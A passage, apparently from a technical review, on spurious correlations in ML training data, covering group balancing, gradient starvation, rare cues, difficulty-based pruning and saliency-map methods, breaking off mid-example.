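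The case for balancing combinations of cues depends largely on whether the core cue is separate from them. With the dogs and cats, a curator can equalise all eight groups and the animal's shape will still predict the class, because shape is not one of the balanced cues. In the four phrases, the pair that a model might memorise also carries the meaning. The XOR result is therefore a strong objection to balancing every combination of words or pixels, but a much weaker one to balancing combinations of cues already known to be irrelevant.

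### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried single-word balancing on real data. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 sentence pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. They searched for a weight for each training example so that, for every word with at least 100 occurrences, each label would have the same total weight among the examples containing it. SNLI alone has 3,866 such words. They also checked 200 random word pairs per dataset that the weights were not designed to balance. The table gives the average gap between a label's share and its target, where zero is perfect balance.

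| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (inference) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

In all three datasets, single words became better balanced but word pairs became worse balanced. On a fourth dataset, MNLI, which had little single-word bias to begin with, the method failed even for single words, raising the gap from 0.022 to 0.084.

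Serrano and colleagues then trained models on the reweighted data. They tested for bias by comparing accuracy on test examples where a word appears with its usual label and on those where it appears with an unusual one. An unbiased model should be equally accurate on both. Pretrained language models still showed very strong evidence of bias on SNLI and QQP, though less than before reweighting. They showed no evidence of bias on QNLI. Models trained from scratch, which had seen no earlier data, were biased on all three datasets.

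Serrano and colleagues suspect that the word pairs bring the single-word biases back. They also offer the simpler explanation that reweighting makes the 13 unusual "nobody" examples count for far more but adds no new ones, so a model has little variety to generalise from. Some unusual examples may also be of poor quality. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and its statistical test detects bias without measuring its size. The result for word pairs is firmer because it comes from counting the data.

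### How many groups there are

A curator who wants to balance known cues in every combination has to count groups. With $K$ classes and $m$ cues that are each present or absent, the number of groups is

$$K \cdot 2^m$$

Two classes and three cues give 16 groups, which is manageable. CelebA needs that many if we balance gender, hair length and waviness, which *DDB* also found to be correlated with hair colour. But 100 classes and 10 cues give 102,400 groups. At 100 images per group, the training set would need 10,240,000 images, all labelled for all ten cues.

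The usual benchmarks don't test many cues at once. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses five of them, each with a single named spurious attribute. The one with the most groups has 25, from five classes and five colours. Ten binary cues would divide the two classes in CelebA's training set of 162,770 portraits into 2,048 groups, with an average of 79 portraits each. Many groups would have far fewer, because correlated cues make some combinations rare.

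Rare combinations are a problem even with one cue. According to *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), the smallest group in a version of the coloured-digit benchmark with ten digits and ten colours has 13 images. Cutting all 100 groups to that size would leave 1,300 of about 55,000 images. In another benchmark, Nico-spurious, six classes and six attribute values give 36 groups, and the smallest has six images. Cutting every group to six would leave 216 of about 9,300 images.

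An easier option is to leave out some combinations of cues. A combination is useless for predicting the class as long as it is equally common in every class, so a curator could keep only the combinations that occur in all classes and match their proportions. The network would then not be trained on the missing combinations, and the training data would not show how it handles them.

### When balancing removes a dependence, and when it does not

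Equal group sizes still don't guarantee that a network ignores the balanced cue. Whether they do depends on how the label and the cue came to be related. In the watermark example, the relation comes from the agency, which supplies mostly dogs and prints watermarks:

```
animal  <---  agency  --->  watermark
   |                            |
   v                            v
 shape in                    mark in
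the picture                the picture
```

An arrow means that one thing influences another. The animal and the watermark do not influence each other, and they are related only through the agency. Curators usually balance such a pair by giving each example the weight

$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

where $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is the cue. In the original 2,000 photographs, a dog with a watermark gets a weight of 0.625 and a dog without one gets 2.5. After weighting, the watermark no longer predicts the animal, and the mark in the picture has no other connection to it. Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing works in this situation.

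Schrouff and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and a band of red or blue noise covered the top of each image. They then changed how the images were related to the label, and tested every network on images in which the extra cues no longer correlated with the label.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
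|---|---|---|
| Noise colour usually matches the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Noise colour balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| First cue balanced, but a green cross also goes with the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Cue balanced, but noise colour depends on the cue and the label together | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The green cross corresponds to an unlabelled cue with its own link to the class, like the children in the cooking pictures.

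The last row resembles the hazy X-rays, where either a disease or an old scanner could cause the haze. The noise had one colour if the label, the cue or both were 1, and the other colour if both were 0. Balancing makes the four combinations of label and cue equally common. Three of them produce the first colour, and in two of those three the label is 1. Seeing that colour therefore raises the probability of label 1 from one half to two thirds.

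Balancing can also create a dependence. This happens when the content of the input causes the label, as when readers decide from a review's text whether it was helpful. Suppose that good writing makes a review more likely to be rated helpful, and that readers of website A give more generous ratings than readers of website B. These are invented counts:

| | Rated helpful | Rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
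| Website A, well written | 900 | 100 |
| Website A, badly written | 500 | 500 |
| Website B, well written | 500 | 500 |
| Website B, badly written | 100 | 900 |

Half of the reviews on each website are well written, so writing quality and website are unrelated. But 70% of A's reviews are rated helpful, and only 30% of B's are. A curator who reweights the reviews to give helpful and unhelpful ones equal weight on each website must count A's unhelpful reviews more heavily, and most of those are badly written. On B, the extra weight goes to helpful reviews, which are mostly well written. After balancing, well-written reviews have about 40% of the weight on A and 60% on B, so the website now predicts writing quality.

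Schrouff and colleagues warn that balancing can spoil other remedies, such as penalising a network if its outputs differ between websites. On the original data, the network could satisfy this penalty and still make full use of writing quality. Balancing makes writing quality differ between the websites, so the penalty then discourages the network from using it.

Their own test used Amazon reviews, with an artificial cue added to common words such as "the". Balancing the cue raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%. They report that balancing greatly reduced overall accuracy, from 65.8% to 57.4%. But they tested each network on data like its own training set, where the unbalanced network could still use the artificial cue. When both networks were tested on the same data without that correlation, the balanced network was slightly more accurate, at 58.3% against 55.8%. The dependence that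 balancing creates is a danger when a curator combines methods, but in this experiment balancing alone did not lower accuracy on fair test data.

Nobody knows the full diagram for real photographs. Using a balanced subset of 4,096 CelebA portraits, Schrouff and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair from 31.4% to 67.4%, while overall accuracy was 83.9%. To find out why a gap remained, they tried pretraining the network and, separately, penalising outputs that depended on gender. The results led them to suspect another cue linked to hair colour, but they found no major one among the recorded attributes. They suggest that several small effects may add up, or that the cue was not recorded.

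### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein calls a cue informative if knowing it changes the odds of a label in the data, and calls a label invariant to a cue if changing only the cue would never change the label. Balancing a cue makes it less informative but doesn't affect invariance, which depends on what the label means.

In Eisenstein's toy grammar, a parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the dish predicts the sentiment. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. The sentiment is still invariant to the dish, so balancing the data to make $\alpha$ zero removes a correlation that a good model should not need.

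Suppose a positive review says that the food "was delicious" with probability $\beta_+$ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise, while a negative review says that it "was disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. Negation is uninformative when $\beta_+ = \beta_-$, and the adjective is uninformative when $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$. If both parameters are 0.9, negation is balanced, but "delicious" appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones.

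Both words are uninformative only if both parameters are exactly one half, so half of all reviews would have to use a negation. Real reviews don't use negation that often, and a larger grammar would add more conditions of the same kind. Eisenstein therefore recommends focusing on cues that are informative even though the label is invariant to them. These include watermarks and pizza, but exclude "not" and "delicious", which can change the label.

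### Correlations worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and argue that some correlations should stay in the data even if curators could remove them. When people communicate, they leave most of the context unsaid and rely on defaults. We assume that someone who receives a gift is happy and that an elephant is taller than a zebra, though both have exceptions. A dataset that made unhappy recipients as common as happy ones would prevent a model from learning the default. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that models learn when a default does not apply, and let models abstain or ask when the context is insufficient. They do, however, want models to unlearn social stereotypes.

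An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports part of this argument. They gradually deleted information about two cues from the internal activations of trained language models. Deleting the information about artificially added exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Deleting the information about how many words two sentences share caused a large drop in accuracy on the hardest group, because the models needed it to compare the sentences.

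The objection has little force for watermarks or hospital scanners, which carry no information about animals or lungs. Schwartz and Stanovsky claim that balancing cannot remove all spurious correlations, but they stress that it can remove some and improve generalisation. The large gain on CelebA is consistent with this.

A recent theoretical result suggests how much partial balancing might achieve. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies a simplified linear classifier that adds up the evidence from one core cue and several spurious ones. Each cue points to the correct class with some probability $\rho$, and in one version of the model its weight in the decision is

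$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Balancing a spurious cue by randomising it reduces its weight to zero. The classifier is right in every group with an intact core cue exactly when the core cue's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining spurious cues.

Suppose the core cue is right 95% of the time and each of three spurious cues is right 90% of the time. The core cue then has a weight of about 2.94, and each spurious cue has a weight of about 2.20. Two or three misleading spurious cues together outweigh the core cue, but one does not. Balancing any two of the three spurious cues is therefore enough.

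Balancing only one of the three spurious cues can make the classifier get some pictures wrong that it used to get right. This happens when two spurious cues point to the wrong class and the third points to the right one. Before balancing, the core cue and the third cue together outweigh the other two, by 5.14 to 4.39. After a curator balances the third cue, only the core cue's 2.94 is left against the 4.39, and the classifier gets these pictures wrong. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as curators balance more cues, although other groups can lose accuracy along the way. Alavi also reports the same pattern in deep networks trained on images.

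This only partly answers whether there is a useful middle ground. Alavi's spurious cues are independent of each other within each class, and the classifier can only add them up. It could not use the combination of a watermark and an indoor scene as a cue, or learn how "not" changes the meaning of "good".

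## How training turns a weak or rare correlation into a learned rule

More than one rule usually fits a training set. Suppose a curator has balanced the watermark across 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, but ten of the dog photographs show a handler's red glove and none of the cat photographs do. A network could label all 2,000 photographs correctly by judging only the animal's shape. It could also do so by answering "dog" whenever a red glove is visible and judging by shape otherwise. The two rules give different answers only for a cat next to a red glove, and the training set contains no such picture, so which rule the network learns depends on the training procedure.

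Whether a network learns to rely on a cue depends partly on the cue's predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input and use it. Balancing lowers the predictivity of one named cue, but it does not make the core cue more available or the unlabelled cues less available.

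### Gradient descent with two cues

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines a simple case with two cues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the core cue always equals it. The spurious cue equals $yB$ in a share $p$ of the examples and $-yB$ in the rest, where $B$ is the size of its signal. A linear classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results.

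Let $a$ be the core cue's weight, and let $b$ be $B$ times the spurious cue's weight, so that $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of the two cues to the score. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the average loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

and gradient descent changes the two contributions at these rates:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = B^2\left[p\,e^{-(a+b)} - (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}\right]$$

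If the core and spurious contributions both start at zero, the core contribution grows at a rate of 1 and the spurious one at $(2p-1)B^2$, where $p$ is how often the spurious cue is right and $B$ is the size of its signal relative to the core cue's. If the spurious cue is right 90% of the time and its signal is as large as the core cue's, its contribution grows 0.8 times as fast. If its signal is twice as large, its contribution grows 3.2 times as fast, and the classifier starts out following the spurious cue wherever the two disagree, even though the core cue is always right.

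The spurious contribution stops growing when the gradients from the examples it helps and the examples it hurts cancel, at $b = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.10 for $p = 0.9$. By then it has lowered the loss on most examples, so the gradient for the core cue is smaller. The core contribution now grows at a rate of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,e^{-a}$. For the same $a$, this is 40% slower than without the spurious cue when $p = 0.9$, and 80% slower when $p = 0.99$. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

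The core cue still overtakes the spurious one, and the classifier then labels every training example correctly. But the spurious contribution stays at 1.10, while the core contribution grows only with the logarithm of training time. If one unit of time is how long the core contribution would take to reach 1 at its initial rate, the spurious contribution is still 10% as large as the core contribution after about 100,000 units and 5% as large after about 5.8 billion. Meanwhile, the classifier can still misclassify pictures in which the spurious cue is much stronger than in training.

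### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this slow decay the effect of statistical skew, meaning that more training examples agree with the spurious cue than contradict it. They prove that, after training time $t$, the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution lies between two bounds of the order of

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

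Both bounds are zero when $p$ is one half, and both grow as the cue becomes more predictive.

Geometric skew would make a classifier rely on the spurious cue even if training never stopped. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the two-cue example, this classifier ignores the spurious cue. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, the max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the training set grows. They do not explain why, but suspect that larger sets contain more rare and difficult examples.

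This growth makes the spurious cue worth using. Relying on the core cue alone requires weights large enough for the whole training set, with size $\|w_{all}\|$. Alternatively, the classifier can use the spurious cue for the many examples that agree with it, and core weights just large enough for the few that do not, with size $\|w_{min}\|$. The second option needs smaller weights overall. With $B = 1$ and $r = \|w_{min}\|/\|w_{all}\|$, the weight of the spurious cue satisfies

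$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. The lower bound is informative only when $r$ is below one quarter. As the two groups approach the same size, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches zero.

Both skews can make a classifier use the spurious cue even when the core cue alone predicts every label. Older explanations often assumed that the core cue was noisy, so that the spurious cue added information, or that the spurious cue was perfectly predictive and simpler. Nagarajan and colleagues exclude both cases by imposing five conditions: the core cue always predicts the label, its distribution is the same in training and testing, the two cues are independent within each class, the spurious cue takes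 only two values in training, and the cues reach the classifier as separate inputs. They prove that, under these conditions, a linear classifier does not rely on the spurious cue when neither skew is present.

The evidence for deep networks comes from experiments. To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated set were less robust to changes in the cue than networks trained without the duplicates, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

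For the same reason, reweighting can remove the statistical skew but leave a geometric skew. This may be why reweighting needed early stopping in the synthetic test by Idrissi and colleagues.

Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of their cat and dog pictures bluish and a minority greenish, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted every test picture green, the network's accuracy fell by more than about 20 points. They traced the failure to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which people cannot see in the pictures. Counting the bluish and greenish pictures in each class would not have revealed this correlation.

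### Which of two cues a network learns

When two cues predict the label equally well, a network relies on the more available one. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were equally present. The network needed by far the most passes through the data to learn the high-level cue on its own. Adding misleading low-level patterns made the network use the high-level cue as well.

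Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more cues, using synthetic pictures of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well. They trained three kinds of network and measured how closely each followed each cue. All three followed colour almost perfectly. Two scored at chance (33.3%) on every other cue, while the third, a convolutional network, also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was no longer a cue, the networks turned to scale. In photographs of faces, they favoured ethnicity, and turned to gender when ethnicity was no longer a cue. Balancing the most available cue may therefore just lead a network to learn the next one.

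A larger set of experiments tested for such an order among 37 properties of text, such as whether a passage was in Spanish or English, contained code, or made false claims. In each test, two properties always occurred together during training. In one, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, and then classified Spanish prose and English code by language. The experiments covered 663 pairs of properties, each with the correlation in both directions.

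The researcher could predict which of two properties the model would follow using a single number for each property, called its strength. These predictions were right in 92.4% of cases, even though the strengths were fitted without the pair being predicted. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest properties, while lying, harmful advice and flattering agreement with the user were among the weakest. If the core cue is one of these weak properties, the model could instead learn almost any visible difference in style between the two classes.

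Making the weaker property more obvious helped only when the two properties were close in strength. It moved the log-odds by about 3.7 on average, while the gap was between 10 and 30 when one property was much stronger. Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training set. Including one of the two missing combinations of properties made the model follow the intended property on the other combination in 69% of pairs, but this usually failed when the gap in strength was large. A curator who leaves one combination of cues out of a training set similarly risks getting a model that follows the unintended cue.

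These results need some caution because language models wrote nearly all the passages and an automated system ran much of the research. The researcher thought the overall account was about 80% likely to be right, but also that at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong. The ranking also held only partly when six properties competed at once.

### How few examples are enough

The red glove appeared in only ten of 2,000 pictures, but a network can learn from even rarer cues. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an earlier case in which the training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained classifier rated every picture with a pink background as more likely to show him.

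To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues added an artificial pattern to a few training images of one class, the target class. After training, they added the same pattern to the test images. Their spurious score is the share of test images $x$ for which

$$f_{target}(x + \text{pattern}) - f_{target}(x) > \epsilon$$

where $f_{target}$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class. With ten classes they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so an image counts if the pattern raises that probability by more than ten percentage points.

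The experiments used three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 training images, two target classes in each, and seven patterns, with five networks trained for each setting. With the strongest pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, the score was significantly higher with three marked images than with none in all six combinations of collection and class. Small squares were generally harder to learn than patterns spread over many pixels.

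A rise of ten percentage points in one probability does not always change the network's answer, so a drop in accuracy is a stricter test. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further when around 10 to 100 training images contained it. Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the networks, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

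Natural cues gave weaker but similar results. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or water. They removed all pictures of one setting from the training set, then put back only a few, all showing the same object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such pictures significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that object.

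In a simplified linear model, reliance on a spurious cue jumps as soon as the share of training examples that contain it rises above zero, if the cue's signal is strong relative to its noise. A cue that looks the same every time, like a printed watermark, is therefore easy to learn from a few examples.

### Why difficult examples matter most

The number of marked examples is only part of the explanation. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) ranked CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, using the size of a network's error on each one early in training. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class, choosing the easiest in one experiment and the hardest in another. The marked images made up 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set.

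After training on the easy marked images, the network misclassified almost no test images of another class that carried the line, but after training on the hard ones, it assigned nearly all of those test images to the marked class. Reliance on the line also rose faster than the difficulty of the marked images. With the easy images, the network used the line at first but stopped in the second half of training.

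This fits how gradient descent behaves in the two-cue example. Once the core cue has brought the loss on an easy picture close to zero, that picture provides little gradient for increasing the network's reliance on the line. The loss on a hard picture stays high, and relying on the line remains a quick way to lower it.

The same thing happened with text. Mulchandani and Kim removed all sentence pairs with negation words from MultiNLI, then added "never" to the end of 100 of its 57,498 contradictions.

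| Where "never" appeared in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.42% |
| In the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| In the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

The easy examples also did some harm, so it is too strong to say that they contribute nothing in text. Still, two training sets with identical counts of every word and label produced very different models. A curator who balances groups by counting examples cannot detect the difference between these sets.

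### Choosing a smaller training set

Mulchandani and Kim used their finding to choose which training examples to delete. In one test, a network learned to tell men from women in CelebA, and only men wore glasses in the training set. Removing the hardest 10% of the pictures of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not improve it.

The method can also work without labels showing which pictures contain glasses. In this test, the cue was weak enough that pictures with glasses were spread evenly across difficulty levels. Removing the hardest pictures in each class therefore also removed the pictures of men with glasses that most influenced the learned rule.

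If the cue is strong, removing difficult pictures can backfire. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of water birds and land birds, 95% of each class appear against a matching background. The background makes even unusual birds easy to classify, so the hardest pictures are mostly of birds against the wrong background, which contradict the cue. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove difficult pictures only from the groups with matching backgrounds, and also equalised the class sizes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.81% to 90.93%, and average accuracy fell from 98.10% to 92.48%.

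Engineers also select smaller training sets, called coresets, to save computation. One common method keeps the hardest examples because they seem the most informative. Mulchandani and Kim recommend the opposite for weak cues. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* compares several selection methods on ten benchmarks. The results below are worst-group accuracies after keeping 40% of the data, with examples ranked by essentially the same error-based score that Mulchandani and Kim used.

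| | Random examples | Hardest examples | Easiest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples helped on the first two benchmarks and hurt on the other two. Selecting examples by how unusual they were, as measured with a pretrained network, changed the strength of the spurious correlation less, but no single choice gave reliably good worst-group accuracy.

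Worst-group accuracy also varied among training sets with equal groups. The researchers built small coresets with the same number of examples from each group, as far as the data allowed, and varied only the difficulty of the examples. On Waterbirds and a benchmark of cars in different settings, choosing the hardest examples from each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random within each group, and often lower. Difficult examples include mislabelled pictures and pictures too unusual to help a network learn the class, so a small set of them may contain little of the core cue.

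A single difficulty score mixes two things, as Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, point out. An example can be hard because its core cue is unclear or because its spurious cue points to the wrong class. They analyse a simplified network in which the core and spurious cues have strengths $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, and a share $\alpha$ of the examples agree with the spurious cue. The network learns the spurious cue first if

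$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

This condition has the same form as the starting rates in the two-cue example. With 95% agreement, the spurious cue needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core cue. With 60% agreement it must be more than five times as strong, and with 50% agreement the condition cannot hold. When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training is below 0.69, the loss of a coin-flip guess, for examples that agree with the spurious cue and above 0.69 for the rest. A difficulty score based on the loss then mostly reflects whether an example agrees with the spurious cue.

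Fazla and Hashemi use two networks to separate the two kinds of difficulty. They train the first with extra weight on the examples it fits most easily, so that it learns the spurious cue, and then train the second to learn what the first has missed. They score each example by the loss it accumulates in each network over training, which is related to how much that network has to memorise it. On Waterbirds, normal training on 10% of the pictures, chosen using these scores, gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than normal training on the full set. The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that the network learns the spurious cue early, so it may work less well for rare cues like the glove.

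Choosing training examples to preserve average accuracy can also harm particular classes. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) reports that existing data-pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers.

### When one class has few examples

A small class gives spurious cues more room even without pruning. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a cue that is present in half of all examples regardless of class. If the rare class has $n$ examples, the chance that all of them share the same value of this cue is

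$$2^{1-n}$$

If a cue has two equally likely values and is unrelated to the class, the chance that all the examples of a rare class share the same value is about 6% for five examples and about 0.2% for ten. With thousands of possible cues, at least one such coincidence becomes likely. Examples from the common class can show that such a cue is useless, because about half of them will have the same value as the rare examples.

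Hackstein and Bender tested how much the extra examples help, using tissue images from several hospitals. They kept the rare class at 100 images and increased the size of the common class. One hospital supplied 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common class. Average accuracy across the groups was lowest when the two classes were the same size, rose with a moderate surplus of common images, and fell again when the common class was 30 times as large. Shrinking the common class to match the rare one can therefore make a spurious cue harder to unlearn, because many of the discarded images contradict it.

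### Model size and pretraining

Network size has no consistent effect on the problem. Yang and colleagues found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare spurious cues more easily, contrary to an earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues.

Pretraining does not reliably prevent the problem. The network that learned a setting from ten photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the model that learned "never" from 100 sentence pairs was a pretrained language model. In the reweighting experiments by Serrano and colleagues, pretraining made a clear difference on only one of three datasets.

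Pretraining can help if it makes the core cue more available. In the experiments on properties of text, fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model raised the strength of every safety-related property, most of all harmful advice. Naming the intended property in the prompt also moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it in most cases, and with the larger model this worked even for lying.

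## How a saliency map is computed and why the number of classes matters

Engineers often use saliency maps to investigate which rule a trained network learned, because counting the cues in the training set does not show this. They must choose which output a map explains, and most choose the logit of the predicted class. With many classes, the resulting map can give a high score to evidence that several classes share and a low score to the cue that decided between them.

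### Four ways to compute a map

In the formulas below, $F$ is the output to explain, such as a logit $z_k$, and $x$ is the image.

The input gradient measures how much $F$ would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turns the gradient into a picture by taking the largest absolute value over the colour channels $c$ at each position:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

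This needs only one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. The absolute value discards whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, and the maximum discards which colour mattered. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) analyses popular variants, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added.

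A gradient can be zero even when a pixel matters. Suppose a score rises with the brightness of a watermark until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the watermark would bring the score down to zero. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual image:

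$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \tau(x - x')\big)\,d\tau$$

In the watermark example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the watermark gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the whole change in $F$. With several pixels, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, whose output is a set of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ records how strongly the network responded to some pattern at each position. Grad-CAM weights each one by the average gradient of $F$ over its $Z$ positions, adds them up, and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

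$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. One of the networks that Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) examined in *DiffGradCAM* has a grid of only 7 by 7. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small watermark can appear only as a blurred patch.

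Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of $F$ at the output and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. It divides the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to the input of a neuron with a relevance of 8, their shares of that relevance are 6 and 2. Practical versions modify this basic rule to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

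The four methods overlap more than their formulas suggest. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that LRP gives the same result as multiplying the input by the gradient in networks built from ReLU units. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does too, if the network also has no bias terms. All four methods start from $F$, so a poor choice of $F$ affects all of them.

### What a map leaves out

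A saliency map shows where the evidence is, but not which property the network used there. In the experiments with coloured shapes described earlier, networks followed colour and mostly ignored form. Both properties occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the shape is consistent with the network using either one. The same is true of texture. Blur or a green tint affects the whole picture, so its contribution may be spread too thinly across the pixels to stand out on the map.

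The influence of an absent object is even harder to see in a saliency map. A network may answer "cat" because there is no watermark in the corner. If the corner and the baseline are both black, Integrated Gradients gives the corner a score of exactly zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The input gradient may highlight the corner, but a viewer would see only ordinary background there.

Dammu and Shah (2023) add in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* that most of these methods explain one image at a time and do not collect patterns that recur across a dataset. Nobody can check every map by eye. People also tend to trust a map that traces the object, but Wang and Wang note that a simple outline detector would also trace the object without using the network.

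### Adding the same function to every logit

A map can describe a logit accurately and still highlight something that has no effect on the answer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, demonstrate this by adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax probabilities do not change:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

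The loss on every image therefore stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla z_k + \nabla g$, where $g$ can be any function, such as one that depends only on the border of the picture. So two networks could give identical probabilities for every image and still have very different saliency maps.

In the difference between two logits, the added function cancels:

$$\nabla\big[(z_a + g) - (z_b + g)\big] = \nabla z_a - \nabla z_b$$

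The difference also determines which of the two classes gets the higher probability. Multi-label tasks do not have this problem because each label's probability depends only on its own logit, so adding $g$ would change the predictions.

The argument proves only that single-logit maps can mislead. In ordinary networks, the gradients of logits often follow the object quite well. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a logit also works as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. When they trained networks to strengthen this property, the gradients became more structured, and when they weakened it, the gradients became less structured. If they are right, the map for "dog" partly shows what makes a picture typical of dogs, which may differ from what made the network choose "dog" over "cat".

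### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a network sorts pictures into two breeds of dog (classes 1 and 2) and cats (class 3). Let $o$ measure how clearly the picture shows a dog's shape, which the two breeds share, and let $w$ measure a watermark. These logits are invented for illustration:

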